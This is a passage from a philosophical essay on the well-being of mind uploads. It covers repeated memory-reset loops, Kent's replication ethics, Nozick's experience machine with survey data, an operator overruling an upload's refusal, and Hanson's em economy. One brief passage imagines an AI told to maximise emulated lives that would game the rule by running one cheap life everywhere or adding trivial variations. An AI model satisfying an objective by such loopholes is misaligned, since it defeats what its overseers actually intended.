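The loop also fulfils a wish every hour, because each time the program restarts, Cora wants to understand the proof and then does. If that counts for 10 units per run, the loop is worth 5 + 6λ an hour, which is more than her ordinary life for any λ, unless ordinary life fulfils other wishes at a similar rate. This seems wrong, because making somebody forget a proof so that she can have the satisfaction of understanding it again is rather like giving her a craving for marshmallows in order to feed it. Under Fehige's rule, a fulfilled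 wish is no better than no wish, so understanding the proof adds nothing to P, while the frustrated wish to go on still counts. The loop is then worth 5 − 4λ an hour and ordinary life is worth 1, so the threshold is λ = 1. Parfit's preferred approach also avoids the problem, because it counts only Cora's preferences about her life as a whole. She wants a life that leads somewhere, and running the proof 10,000 times does not bring her closer to one.

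Many hedonists will reply that the frustrated wish can't harm Cora because she never feels it. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues more generally that something can benefit or harm us only if it affects what our experiences are like. If fulfilled wishes could benefit people without affecting their experience, he reasons, they could do so after death. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson badly wanted people to appreciate their work, and after they died a great many people did. Yet we still think of their lives as unfortunate, which Bramble takes to show that the later success did them no good. But they presumably wanted recognition while they were alive to enjoy it, and that wish stayed frustrated. They were also lonely and unhappy, which counts against a life on almost any theory. So their examples are weak evidence that Cora's wish doesn't matter, though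 they do suggest that an unnoticed fulfilment is worth less than a preference theorist might expect.

### Whether a repeated life adds anything

The fullest treatment of repetition is *Replication Ethics*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, whose terminally ill 21-year-olds include a woman called Alice. Kent allows four options for emulating them:

- run the same life of Alice N times in parallel, on separate computers;
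- run that life N times in series, one run after another;
- run N different lives, those of Alice, Bob and so on, in parallel;
- run those N different lives in series.

Each emulation includes a world rich enough to make the life worth living. The program is deterministic and takes any random events it needs from the same pre-made list every time, so Alice's lives match in every detail. None of the Alices knows about the others.

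Kent finds no good reason to prefer running lives in parallel to running them in series. A catastrophe might interrupt a long series, but if every run is certain to finish, it is hard to see why the timing should matter. The choice between repeating the same life and running different lives is harder. If each life has value V and values add up, N lives are worth NV in either case. Repeating Alice also takes less work, since it requires one brain scan instead of N, and engineers need to make only one program more efficient. So anyone who simply adds up the value of lives should run Alice over and over, just as Cora's operator runs her hour.

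Kent sets two intuitions against this. *Replication futility* is the idea that running Alice's life N times is no more valuable than running it once. Someone might hold this because they think identical runs produce only one set of experiences, or because they think the later experiences are distinct but worthless. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker idea that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. Kent points out that the reason an eleventh orange pleases us less than the first doesn't apply here. We get tired of oranges, but nobody outside ever meets the Alices, and Alice can't get tired of a life she doesn't remember. He still finds it hard to believe that a universe with a billion identical Alices is as good as one with a billion different people. He would be happy to be promised an extra year of life as an emulation, but the further promise of exact repeats of that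 year would add little to his gratitude. He also considers whether fairness explains the intuition, since Alice would get N lives while the others got none.

Kent looks for guidance in Parfit's discussion of a person who divides into two. Parfit noticed that the two resulting people would together have twice as many years to live as the original person had left, which might be a reason to welcome division. He still concluded that division was about as good as ordinary survival. Kent reads this as leaning towards futility, though he notes that Parfit never explained why the extra years should count for so little. The reading is uncertain because Parfit's two people live different lives in the same world, unlike identical runs in isolation.

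Kent argues that the problem remains even if the runs differ slightly. If a glitch once or twice in one of Alice's lives briefly changes the shade of a pixel in her vision, with no further effects, that life is worth almost exactly what it was before. N slightly glitchy lives should therefore be worth almost exactly as much as N perfect ones, even if no two of the glitchy lives are the same. If perfect repeats add nothing, near-perfect repeats add almost nothing, so the operator can't make Cora's loop much more valuable by changing the colour of the curtains each time.

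We then have to say how similar two lives must be before the second loses value. Kent asks for a distance d(L, L′) between lives and a function δ, with δ(0) = 0, such that whenever d(L, L′) < ε, the values of the two lives differ by less than δ(ε). He also wants a rule for the combined value of N lives, based on the distances between them. He imagines telling an artificial intelligence to maximise the number of emulated lives. Without such a rule, it would find the life that was easiest to emulate and run it everywhere, and if we told it that identical lives don't count separately, it would add trivial variations.

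But any finite measure of distance might imply that some groups of people alive today are worth less because they resemble one another. Kent warns that such arguments could become a disguised way to dehumanise disliked groups. He suggests treating the distance between any two existing humans as infinite for practical purposes. This doesn't settle whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's, and it may not work indefinitely for humans either. If the space of possible lives is compact (roughly, that a finite number of small regions can cover it), then for any given distance, a large enough population must contain two lives within that distance of each other. Kent ends without a satisfactory answer and says he knows of nobody who claims to have one.

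Kent never argues from Alice's wishes. In every run she gets a whole life in which to learn and change, so repetition need not frustrate anything she wants. If a billion Alices are worth less than a billion different people, the reason must be something other than frustrated wishes. Some of Kent's intuitions are about how interesting or fair the universe would be, and a less interesting universe might be worse without being worse for Alice. His muted gratitude for a repeated year is more relevant to Cora, because it concerns what the repeats are worth to the person who lives them.

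Under replication futility, Cora's loop is worth 5 units in total and her ordinary life 10,000. Inferiority may or may not reverse the original verdict, depending on how the value of each run declines. If every run is worth 99% of the one before, the loop's total never exceeds 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so the ordinary life is better. But if the value of a run falls from 5 to 2 and stays there, the loop still beats an ordinary life at 1 unit an hour.

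### What a loop of pain implies

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, gives a strong reason to doubt that repeats count for nothing. He contrasts Duplication, the view that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, with Unification, the view that they share one. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, and a hedonist has no reason to object. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody would become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so Unification would imply that nobody can cause new pain or pleasure.

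Bostrom also applies this to copies separated in time. If Unification were true, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain went through millions of years ago. That is a good reason to think Cora has a new experience each time, although it feels exactly like the last one.

The view that the later experiences are distinct but have no value is harder to defend if the operator repeats Cora's worst hour instead of her best. If repeats don't matter, 10,000 hours of agony are no worse for her than one, which is very hard to believe. If repeated pain matters but repeated pleasure doesn't, we need a reason for the difference, and it can't be that she forgets, since she forgets both. Bramble's version of hedonism emphasises the diversity of a person's pleasures, which would let a hedonist object to Cora's loop, but a hedonist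 who says that a repeated pleasure adds nothing faces the same question about pain. According to podcast notes by Mortality Matters, the work of the philosopher John Martin Fischer hints at the opposite idea, that repetition can't use up the value of something intrinsically valuable.

Appealing to the value of growth avoids this difficulty. An objective list theorist can say that each hour of pain is bad and each happy hour is good, but that the happy loop lacks something else that is good for Cora. This explanation seems better than the claim that the repeats are worthless. But the happiness in the loop still counts on this view, so enough repeats will outweigh the lack of growth unless the value of growth also accumulates or takes priority over happiness.

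### Tedium, forgetting and endless growth

Cora's operator could claim to have solved a problem that an ordinary immortal life would face. In *The Makropulos case*, Williams argues that immortality would be meaningless whether or not a person's character changes. If her character stays much the same, she can find only so many things worthwhile, and after enough time she will have done them all and become bored, like Elina Makropulos. If her character changes so much that she always has something new to want, her distant future self will have aims so foreign to her present ones that she has no reason to look forward to that life as her own.

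The usual replies try to show that a person can stay interested without changing character. *Immortal Curiosity* (2013) accepts that an immortal person's character must remain constant but argues that Williams overlooked curiosity. *Against the Tedium of Immortality* (2012) observes that people forget things and can enjoy them again, and that satisfied desires often return after a while. Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, agrees that endless projects, or forgotten ones taken up again, might prevent boredom, but only for people with traits that nobody is currently well placed to detect in themselves. That is a reason to keep the option of stopping, though it doesn't show that stopping is better.

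Cora's loop relies only on forgetting. In *Goldfish Pool Immortality*, Schwitzgebel (2014) starts from a Neil Gaiman story about ornamental carp with a thirty-second memory, which are surprised by their little pool every time they swim round it. He argues that human immortality would be partly like this, since eighty billion neurons can hold only so much memory. He then asks whether uploads with very long lives should want a small pool, perhaps one peak experience repeated for ever, or a large one, with a wide range of experiences before they forget. He guesses that a goldfish would say yes if asked whether it wanted to keep going. But in reply to readers, he admits that the lack of growth seems "a bit flat", which might be a reason to prefer a larger pool.

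A longer loop gives variety without lasting growth. If Cora's loop ran for eighty years, she could learn a great deal, fall in love and change her mind about most things before the reset. That seems far better than an hour, which suggests that she could get much of what she wants within a long enough loop. Schwitzgebel distinguishes commitments that require progress or closure from those that don't. A goldfish committed to commenting on other fish's fins can do so for ever, whereas someone who wants to solve every problem on a list makes no progress if she keeps forgetting the solutions.

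Even without a reset, an upload on fixed hardware can't keep changing for ever. A program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself exactly. For anything as complex as a brain, 2ⁿ is so large that the hardware would fail long before this happened. But fulfilling a literal wish to keep changing for ever would require memory that keeps growing.

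The cryonics advocate R. Michael Perry (2013) argues in *Deconstructing Deathism* that endlessly running through a limited set of experiences is not true immortality, because an immortal person must keep growing and be able to recall an ever larger past. He is answering the essayist George Hart, who claims that in infinite time everyone would eventually want to die, because anything that remains possible is bound to happen. Perry replies that an event may never happen if its probability falls fast enough. If the chance of a suicidal episode is 1% a year and halves every century, the chance of ever having one is 77%. If the yearly chance halves every 30 years instead, the chance of ever having one is 35%. Hart's conclusion therefore does not follow, though Perry has no evidence that growth would make such episodes rarer at either rate.

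Growth creates a problem that the loop doesn't have. As Cora's memory expands, her first century becomes a trillionth of what she remembers, and the person she is now might effectively disappear. Perry calls this dilution and suggests scheduling time for old memories. Cora could give the nth century a fraction c/(n + c − 1) − c/(n + c) of the time she spends remembering. Each century's second term cancels the next century's first, so the fractions for N centuries add up to 1 − c/(N + c). This is always below 1, so she always has time for a new century without reducing any earlier century's fraction. With c = 10, the first century gets about 9% of the time and the fortieth about 0.4%. Perry concedes that nobody knows whether the universe could supply enough storage.

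Perry's picture of growth appeals to somebody like Cora, who wants to explore and remember, but it gives Dan less reason to leave his loop. Perry says that a life should always offer something new to learn from and that pleasure alone is not enough, though he mostly describes why he finds the prospect exhilarating. He could find it exhilarating because growth is good for everyone or because he wants it.

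### Becoming someone with other wishes

If Cora leaves the loop and grows for a thousand years, she may no longer care about proofs. Williams would say that she then has no reason now to want that future. But she also wants to find out who she will become, and she can't do that if she keeps all her present tastes. Similarly, a girl who wants to grow up gets what she wanted when she becomes a woman bored by dolls, even if the girl would have found that hard to imagine.

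Cora presumably wants to change by learning things and reacting to them, so the operator could not satisfy her by choosing new tastes for her at random every week. She also wants to be the one who changes. The theologian John Hick, whom Perry quotes, reread the diary he had kept at fifteen and felt that the boy was somebody whose career he followed with interest, but not himself. Perry says that he can identify with himself even in early childhood, and he thinks a change of mind can fulfil the earlier person instead of replacing them. Hick's case suggests that feeling like the same person is not essential. The boy may have wanted to become a thoughtful adult, and he did, even though the adult did not identify with him. But if the man had none of the boy's memories and had not developed out of him, it would be hard to say that the boy's wish to grow had come true.

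The preference term must still account for the wishes that Cora drops along the way. Suppose her wish to keep changing has strength 40 and her other present wishes have a total strength of 30, of which she will fulfil 10 and lose interest in 20. If abandoned wishes count as frustrated, P is 40 + 10 − 20 = 30. If she wanted those things only for as long as she still cared about them, the 20 is not subtracted and P is 50. Either way, changing is better for her than keeping all her present tastes and fulfilling those other wishes, because that would frustrate her wish to keep changing and P would be 30 − 40 = −10.

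Cora might also change into someone like Dan, who after a long life wants his best hour repeated for ever. That would frustrate the young Cora's wish if she wanted never to stop changing, but fulfil it if she wanted to go wherever her own learning took her.

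## An upload that refuses to be made blissful

Felix is a grumpy upload who lives in a virtual town with other uploads, including his daughter, and he has 300 units of happiness ahead of him. Unlike Cora's operator, who started her loop without asking, Felix's operator offers him a choice. It could permanently raise his mood setting, so that his present life would feel wonderful, or move him into a private simulated life with a perfect imitation of his daughter, which he would take for the real thing. Either change would give him 900 units. Felix refuses both. The operator overrules him, then deletes his distress about it and his memory of having refused.

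On the simple welfare calculus, Felix has gained 600 units, and his distress, the only harm, is gone. Adding the preference term can reverse this result. If his wish to be left as he is has strength 40, and the operator does not edit that wish as well, leaving him alone is worth 300 + 40λ and overruling him is worth 900 − 40λ. Leaving him alone is then better if λ is above 7.5. As with Ada, a large enough gain in happiness outweighs the preference for any finite λ, so anyone who thinks the operator must leave Felix alone no matter how happy the edit would make him needs a different argument.

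The two offers also differ in how much Felix would know. With a higher mood setting, he would still know what was happening in his life but feel better about it than he thinks he should. In the simulation, he would be wrong about nearly everything he cares about. A preference view that counted only whether he believed his wishes had come true would support the simulation, but P counts whether they have actually come true.

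### The experience machine as an argument against hedonism

The philosopher Robert Nozick described an experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces the later version. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. If you enter, you stay for the rest of your life and forget that you entered. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would enter.

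Nozick expected most people to say no. His argument against hedonism then runs as follows:

1. If only experiences make a life go well, a machine that improved your experiences for life would make your life go better.
2. The machine would improve your experiences.
3. Entering it would not make your life go better.
4. So experiences are not the only thing that makes a life go well.

The first premise follows from hedonism and the second is part of the story, so the dispute is mostly about the third. Nozick gives three reasons for it. We want to write a poem, not just feel as if we were writing one. We also care about what kind of people we are, and we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. These reasons apply more clearly to Felix's simulation than to his mood setting. A blissful Felix could still translate a novel or help his daughter move house, whereas in the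 simulation he would only seem to.

Most people's refusal does not prove the third premise. Most people also want to be rich, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because reality is good for them. A hedonist can answer by finding a better explanation of why people refuse.

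### Three ways to explain the refusal away

People may refuse because they don't accept the terms of the story. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students to explain their answers, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that ignored some stipulation. People cite possible breakdowns or responsibilities to others, for example, although Nozick ruled out both concerns. Weijers counted another 10% as overreacting to the scenario, some because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The Encyclopedia objects to this, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Even without both groups, more than half of the refusals remain. But, as Weijers acknowledges, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

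Felix has more reason to doubt than Weijers's students. He is considering a permanent change to his mind, and the operator proposing it turns out to ignore refusals. If he says no because he distrusts the operator, we learn little from his answer about whether a change that worked perfectly would be good for him.

A second explanation is that people want reality because it usually pleases them. False friends and false beliefs tend to end in disappointment, so people learn to want the truth, and they go on wanting it even when a lie would feel better. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued along these lines that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. The strongest form of this explanation requires that only pleasure ever motivates people, and those who turn down the machine look like counterexamples. A weaker form requires only that pleasure has some influence. People put off going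 to the dentist even though they would suffer less in the long run if they went, and the thought of climbing into the machine might deter them in the same way.

Silverstein's explanation weakens Nozick's argument because it accounts for the wish for reality without assuming that reality is good for us. But it doesn't show that the wish has no value beyond the pleasure that produced it. A father may have come to love his child partly because the child's smiles rewarded him. He now wants the child to do well, and he would not accept the smiles as a substitute. To conclude that λ is zero, a hedonist must add that a wish can't matter more than whatever caused it, and few people would accept that about their wishes for their children.

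The third explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If people refuse the machine only because it would change their lives, those already inside should refuse to leave.

### What people choose when the details change

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

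Weijers wanted a version that favoured neither starting point. In August 2012 he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Some got Nozick's original question. Others read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. They had to say which life would be best for Boris himself from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, then gave a similar story to people recruited online, but made Boris equally happy whichever life he chose.

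Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with two pills. An "experience pill" makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, and a "functioning pill" improves their abilities. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested a machine that each person enters alone, where they meet improved imitations of the people they know. In a second version, all the person's family and friends have already entered machines of their own. The table shows the share of people who chose the machine or the pill in each case.

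| Experiment | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 24 students in each group | Stay in the machine or leave for a real life he did not describe | 46% |
| | Stay or leave for prison | 87% |
| | Stay or leave for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 16% |
| Weijers, 77 students | A machine life or a real one for Boris, with far more pleasure in the machine | 55% |
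| Rowland, 81 online respondents | A machine life or a real one for Boris, with equal happiness in both | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| | Take the functioning pill | 89% |
| Weijers, 140 online respondents | Enter a machine alone | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 online respondents | Enter alone after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

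De Brigard's results are weaker evidence of bias than people sometimes suggest. When he reversed Nozick's question, 13% chose reality in the group told they would wake up in prison, but a slight majority chose to leave the machine when he said nothing about life outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13% with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. De Brigard never asked his students Nozick's original question. His groups were also small: with 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with about 30% to 70% in the population they came from.

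Leaving would have given the Monaco group both reality and a very pleasant life, yet half of them chose to stay. De Brigard thinks this was status quo bias, and when he told students that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay. But Basil Smith (2011) pointed out that leaving would mean losing their friends and starting again somewhere strange, and it isn't irrational to want to keep the people you love. If Smith is right, some of what looks like bias is a preference. Felix shares that preference, because no number of pleasant strangers would make up for losing his daughter.

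Between Weijers's original question and his final version of Boris, the share of people choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. In his 2019 talk, he attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a history in both worlds. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, but on these figures the bias explains at most 24 of the 40 points. The wording and the sample clearly matter too. Depending on the experiment, 16%, 29% or 42% of people would enter something like Nozick's machine, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any one of these figures.

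People's answers to the two versions of the Boris case are more consistent than they first appear. Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good for us but that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. They would send Boris to the machine when life there is far more enjoyable, and to reality when both lives are equally happy. Someone with this view could accept that staying in reality has some value for Felix and still think that another 600 units would be worth more.

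Rowland's result has two weaknesses. His respondents had to choose one life or the other, so a hedonist could not answer that they were equally good. He replies that a hedonist with no preference would have picked the machine about half the time, and that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference. The second weakness is harder to fix. If both lives are equally happy, choosing reality gives up no happiness, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem. It makes the choice very weak evidence of how much weight reality deserves. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) add that people may prefer the real one of two identical lives because it does more good for others, which is a moral reason and not a reason to think the life goes better for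 the person living it.

Felix's mood setting is closer to the experience pill than to the experience machine, since it changes how he feels without deceiving him. Just over half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents would take that pill. Far more would take the functioning pill, which suggests that most people don't object to altering their minds with technology in itself. The experience pill is still odd because it would separate people's feelings from their circumstances. If Felix's daughter died, he would feel wonderful at her funeral, and he may strongly prefer not to.

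Felix objects to the operator's simulation because his daughter would not be in it. Weijers concludes from his newer experiments that people care more about continuing their relationships than about reality. Most participants said they would enter a machine if everybody they loved had already done so, even though they would only ever meet imitations. This may understate how much reality matters, because staying behind would also have been lonely. But it suggests that "contact with reality" is often a poor description of what people want. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there. The people they meet there are real, however, just as Felix's daughter is real although their town is virtual.

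### How far these answers bear on value

None of these experiments tests the preference view directly, which would require comparing two people who differ only in what they want. Suppose Gwen has a life just like Felix's, but after thinking carefully she wants the simulation. On the preference view, the simulation would be good for her and bad for him. On an objective list that includes reality, it would deprive both of them of something valuable. On hedonism, it would be good for both. Weijers and Rowland asked what was best for Boris without saying what Boris wanted, so their respondents may have been thinking about the value of reality or assuming that he shared their wish for it.

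Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the common claim that the experience machine refutes hedonism but not the preference view, since most people want to live in reality. If we think Gwen would be making a mistake, the machine is also a problem for the preference view, because she would be getting exactly what she wanted. The intuition that life in the machine is poor for anyone supports an objective list, and only the intuition that it is worse for Felix than for Gwen supports λ.

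In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave about 2,700 people hypothetical choices and asked which option they would choose and which they expected to make them happier. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that left time for six. The two answers agreed a little over 80% of the time, somewhat less often than Tomasik guessed for his own selfish preferences. When they differed, concerns such as a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped explain the choice.

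This makes it hard to claim that people's wishes are just forecasts of their own happiness. The respondents gave both answers themselves, so a mistaken forecast can't explain why the two differed. But a hedonist about well-being can accept that people want things other than happiness. She can say that someone who takes the better-paid job has made a sacrifice if she did it for her family, and has chosen badly if she did it for status. The experiment shows that people want these other things, but not whether getting them makes their lives go better.

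Philosophers are more reluctant than the public to enter the experience machine. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 77% said they would not enter it and 13% said they would. A little over half accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory of well-being, roughly a fifth favoured desire satisfaction and about a tenth favoured hedonism. These figures suggest that many of the philosophers who reject the machine do so because they think reality, knowledge or friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. Their view is a reason to think Felix would lose something in the simulation, but it gives no special importance to his refusal.

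Philosophers may also be repeating what their textbooks taught them. When Guido Löhr (2018) gave philosophers several versions of the experience machine, they were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others broke the terms of the story or added to it. One philosopher explained that he could not ignore his husband and son.

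### A refusal that binds even if bliss would be better

Even if a hedonist is right about well-being and Felix would be better off blissful, it doesn't follow that the operator may make him so. Doctors generally have to accept a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when they are sure the patient would be better off with it. The usual reason is autonomy, a person's authority to run their own life by their own judgement. If Felix has this authority, his refusal is a veto, and the operator wrongs him by ignoring it, even if Felix gains 600 units and never finds out.

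As with Cora, we can separate the veto from the value of what Felix wanted by supposing that a hardware fault makes the change. If a fault raises his mood setting and nobody can repair it, he feels wonderful, though he still thinks he would rather be his old self. It is hard to feel very sorry for him, at least until something happens that he would want to grieve over. Most of what seemed wrong when the operator made the same change must therefore have been that the operator overruled him. If a fault instead moves him into the simulation, his real daughter knocks at an empty house while he dotes on an imitation of her. Nobody has wronged him in this case either, but he has still not got something he badly wanted. So his refusal of the mood setting seems to matter mainly as a veto, while in the simulation he also loses something that a preference term or an objective list would count.

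Even a large λ would differ from a veto in two ways. First, it would treat Felix and Gwen alike. If her wish for the simulation has strength 40, refusing to build it for her frustrates as much preference as overruling Felix does, yet forcing Felix into a simulation seems far worse than declining to make one for Gwen. Second, a sum of preferences allows trade-offs between people. If overruling Felix would stop two other operators from overruling two other uploads, maximizing the sum would mean overruling him, other things being equal. A defender of the veto can say that Felix's operator has to respect his refusal, whatever other operators are doing.

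Tomasik thinks the preference view captures individual autonomy better than the happiness view does, because it is less likely to justify sending people to the pleasure chambers against their will. But he distinguishes it from libertarianism, since on the preference view a person may have to act against her own wishes to satisfy those of other people or of her future self. So counting a person's preferences does not automatically give her a veto. And if hedonism is true, respecting Felix's refusal leaves him 600 units worse off.

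### The case for overruling Felix

The best argument for overruling Felix is that his gloom, which the operator wants to cure, may be the reason he refuses the cure. Low mood makes people expect little from any change. Felix has also never felt what the operator is offering. Tomasik says that the brain's response to having an experience should arguably count for more than the person's prediction of it in deciding what the person really prefers. De Brigard's results suggest that if Felix had always lived at the higher setting, he might well have wanted to keep it, in which case his refusal partly reflects where he happened to start.

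Felix's future self, who has no say today, will also bear the consequences of his refusal. In twenty years he will be living with a grumpiness he could have lost, and his preferences then matter too. Tomasik reasons the same way about people who take reckless risks, weighing what they want now against what their future selves will want. We already stop delirious patients from pulling out their drips, and they are usually grateful afterwards.

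But delirious patients can't make a considered judgement, and treatment restores that ability. If Felix is severely depressed, the same reasoning supports treating him until he can think clearly and then asking him again, but not making him blissful for good. If he is merely grumpy, he is competent to refuse, and the operator can offer him a week at the higher setting. The operator would then restore the old setting, leave his memories of the week intact, and ask what he wants. Asking him while he was blissful would be less useful, because a high enough setting might make him agree to anything. If he still said no, neither ignorance nor a simple dislike of trying something new could explain his refusal.

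Tomasik also warns that overriding people's stated wishes can make them resentful and open the way to authoritarian leaders. These dangers are closely connected for an upload. Among biological people, resentment is a harmful result of overruling somebody, but it also helps others notice that something may have gone wrong. Felix's operator has deleted both the resentment and the memory of the refusal. Nobody can now learn from Felix that the operator made a mistake, and the operator can do the same to the next upload who objects.

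Tomasik's intuitions about liberty don't always protect choice, however. He would not force somebody to accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park. But if a person wanted that trade even though, at the level of their neurons, the pain of the kick would outweigh the pleasure of the rides, he would be inclined to stop them. This suggests he is partly concerned with protecting people from pain, which doesn't help Felix, because the operator wants to give him pleasure.

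A veto would be hardest to respect if Felix were in agony and refused all relief. Freud's refusal of painkillers seems acceptable partly because he knew what he was refusing and could change his mind the next morning. A single refusal should not bind an upload to centuries of pain, so the operator should keep asking. The need to let Felix change his mind also counts against permanent bliss. If he refuses bliss today, he can still accept it next year, but once he is in a simulation that he takes for his real life, he will not think to ask to leave.

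## Unhappy copies that want to go on living

Felix turned down an offer of happiness. An upload might also want to live when very little happiness is on offer, and if copying were cheap, such minds could become the most common kind. The economist Robin Hanson has written about such an economy since the 1990s and thinks most lives in it could be worth living. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued with him about it online and wanted to avoid it. In the scenario they discussed, huge numbers of copies earn just enough to pay for their hardware and are deleted once a cheaper program can do the job.

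### How copying favours minds that want to live

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her possessions, her spouse or her job. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. As long as lawyers earn more than this minimum, she has reason to agree to another copy. But each new copy competes with the others for work, so wages fall to the lowest level she will accept. Lawyers who insist on more lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

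Uploads would evolve faster than biological people because a copy has its original's values exactly and can start work at once, while children take years to grow up and often reject their parents' values. After many rounds of copying, Hanson expects the typical upload to be capable, willing to work for little, and attached to life even when life is hard or short. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay the cost of their hardware.

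However, Hanson doesn't expect uploads to cling to every copy. If making a short-lived copy is often profitable, uploads who dread its deletion will make fewer copies than those who see deletion as something like being too drunk to remember a party. This favours minds that want to be alive somewhere, and it may weaken any particular copy's wish to continue. An unhappy upload that badly wants its own program to keep running is only one type that competition might produce.

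Nothing in this process rewards feeling good for its own sake. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes, but does not predict, a possible outcome called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which uploads are conscious but spend their time on dull, intense, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and dancing presumably helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but they may not help an upload earn enough to pay for another copy. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for assuming that competition will preserve the things people enjoy.

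### What Hanson and Armstrong disagree about

Hanson's own picture is much more cheerful. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* (2016), he says that most uploads, which he calls "ems", can barely afford to exist, although they work hard for at least half their waking hours. But they work in beautiful virtual surroundings without intense hunger, cold, illness or pain. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, driven people who love their jobs. They remember plenty of recent leisure and a long history of success. Hanson concludes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

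He also thinks that poverty in itself is less terrible than rich people imagine, and he titled one of his blog posts *Poor Folks Do Smile*. Almost everyone lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, and being poor hurts less when nearly everyone else is poor too. According to a summary of his 2008 post *When Life is Cheap, Death is Cheap*, human cultures have adapted even to genocide, and ems would probably adapt as well. Adaptation could mean that people's feelings recover or only that they carry on, and carrying on would do little to show that their lives are good.

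The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well ems would live. He asks why their creators wouldn't threaten them with the hunger and pain that virtual reality makes avoidable. Hanson answers that employers in advanced economies hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that today's workers would quit if they were treated that way, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear motivated them powerfully. Hanson's answer therefore depends on ems being free, even if they are poor. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he says that having a low wage is not like being a slave.

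Evidence about poor humans only partly supports Hanson. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view that life on very little is just as enjoyable. The psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001) interviewed 83 slum dwellers, pavement dwellers and sex workers in Calcutta, who on average rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral but rated particular parts of their lives positively. They faced hunger and disease, which ems could avoid, but they also had families, and Hanson expects ems to have much less contact with children.

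Armstrong's objection would hold even if ems weren't miserable. He said he would prefer people's lives to be better rather than more numerous. Hanson suggested that Armstrong must think the lives of most animals, and of most humans in history, were not worth living, and that he wanted to stop change to keep people like himself in charge. Armstrong rejected both claims. He said he would welcome a world with no mathematicians, no men, and nobody like him in almost any other respect, if that avoided a future full of death, with little individual choice and possibly a lot of pain. Hanson replied that any competitive world contains a lot of "death" in a broad sense, and that whether it terrifies individuals depends on their psychology and how they think of it.

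Hanson said that his scenario, compared with life now, would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that he liked the sound of that. If a billion people have 50 units of happiness each and a trillion ems have 1 unit each, simply adding up happiness gives the ems a total 20 times as large. Armstrong can accept every number in that comparison and still prefer the billion. The preference term doesn't settle this dispute, because a trillion fulfilled wishes to live would add to the ems' total just as their happiness does. The term matters more if Hanson is wrong about how ems feel, and they are unhappy but want to go on living.

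### Whether a wish to live shows that a life is worth living

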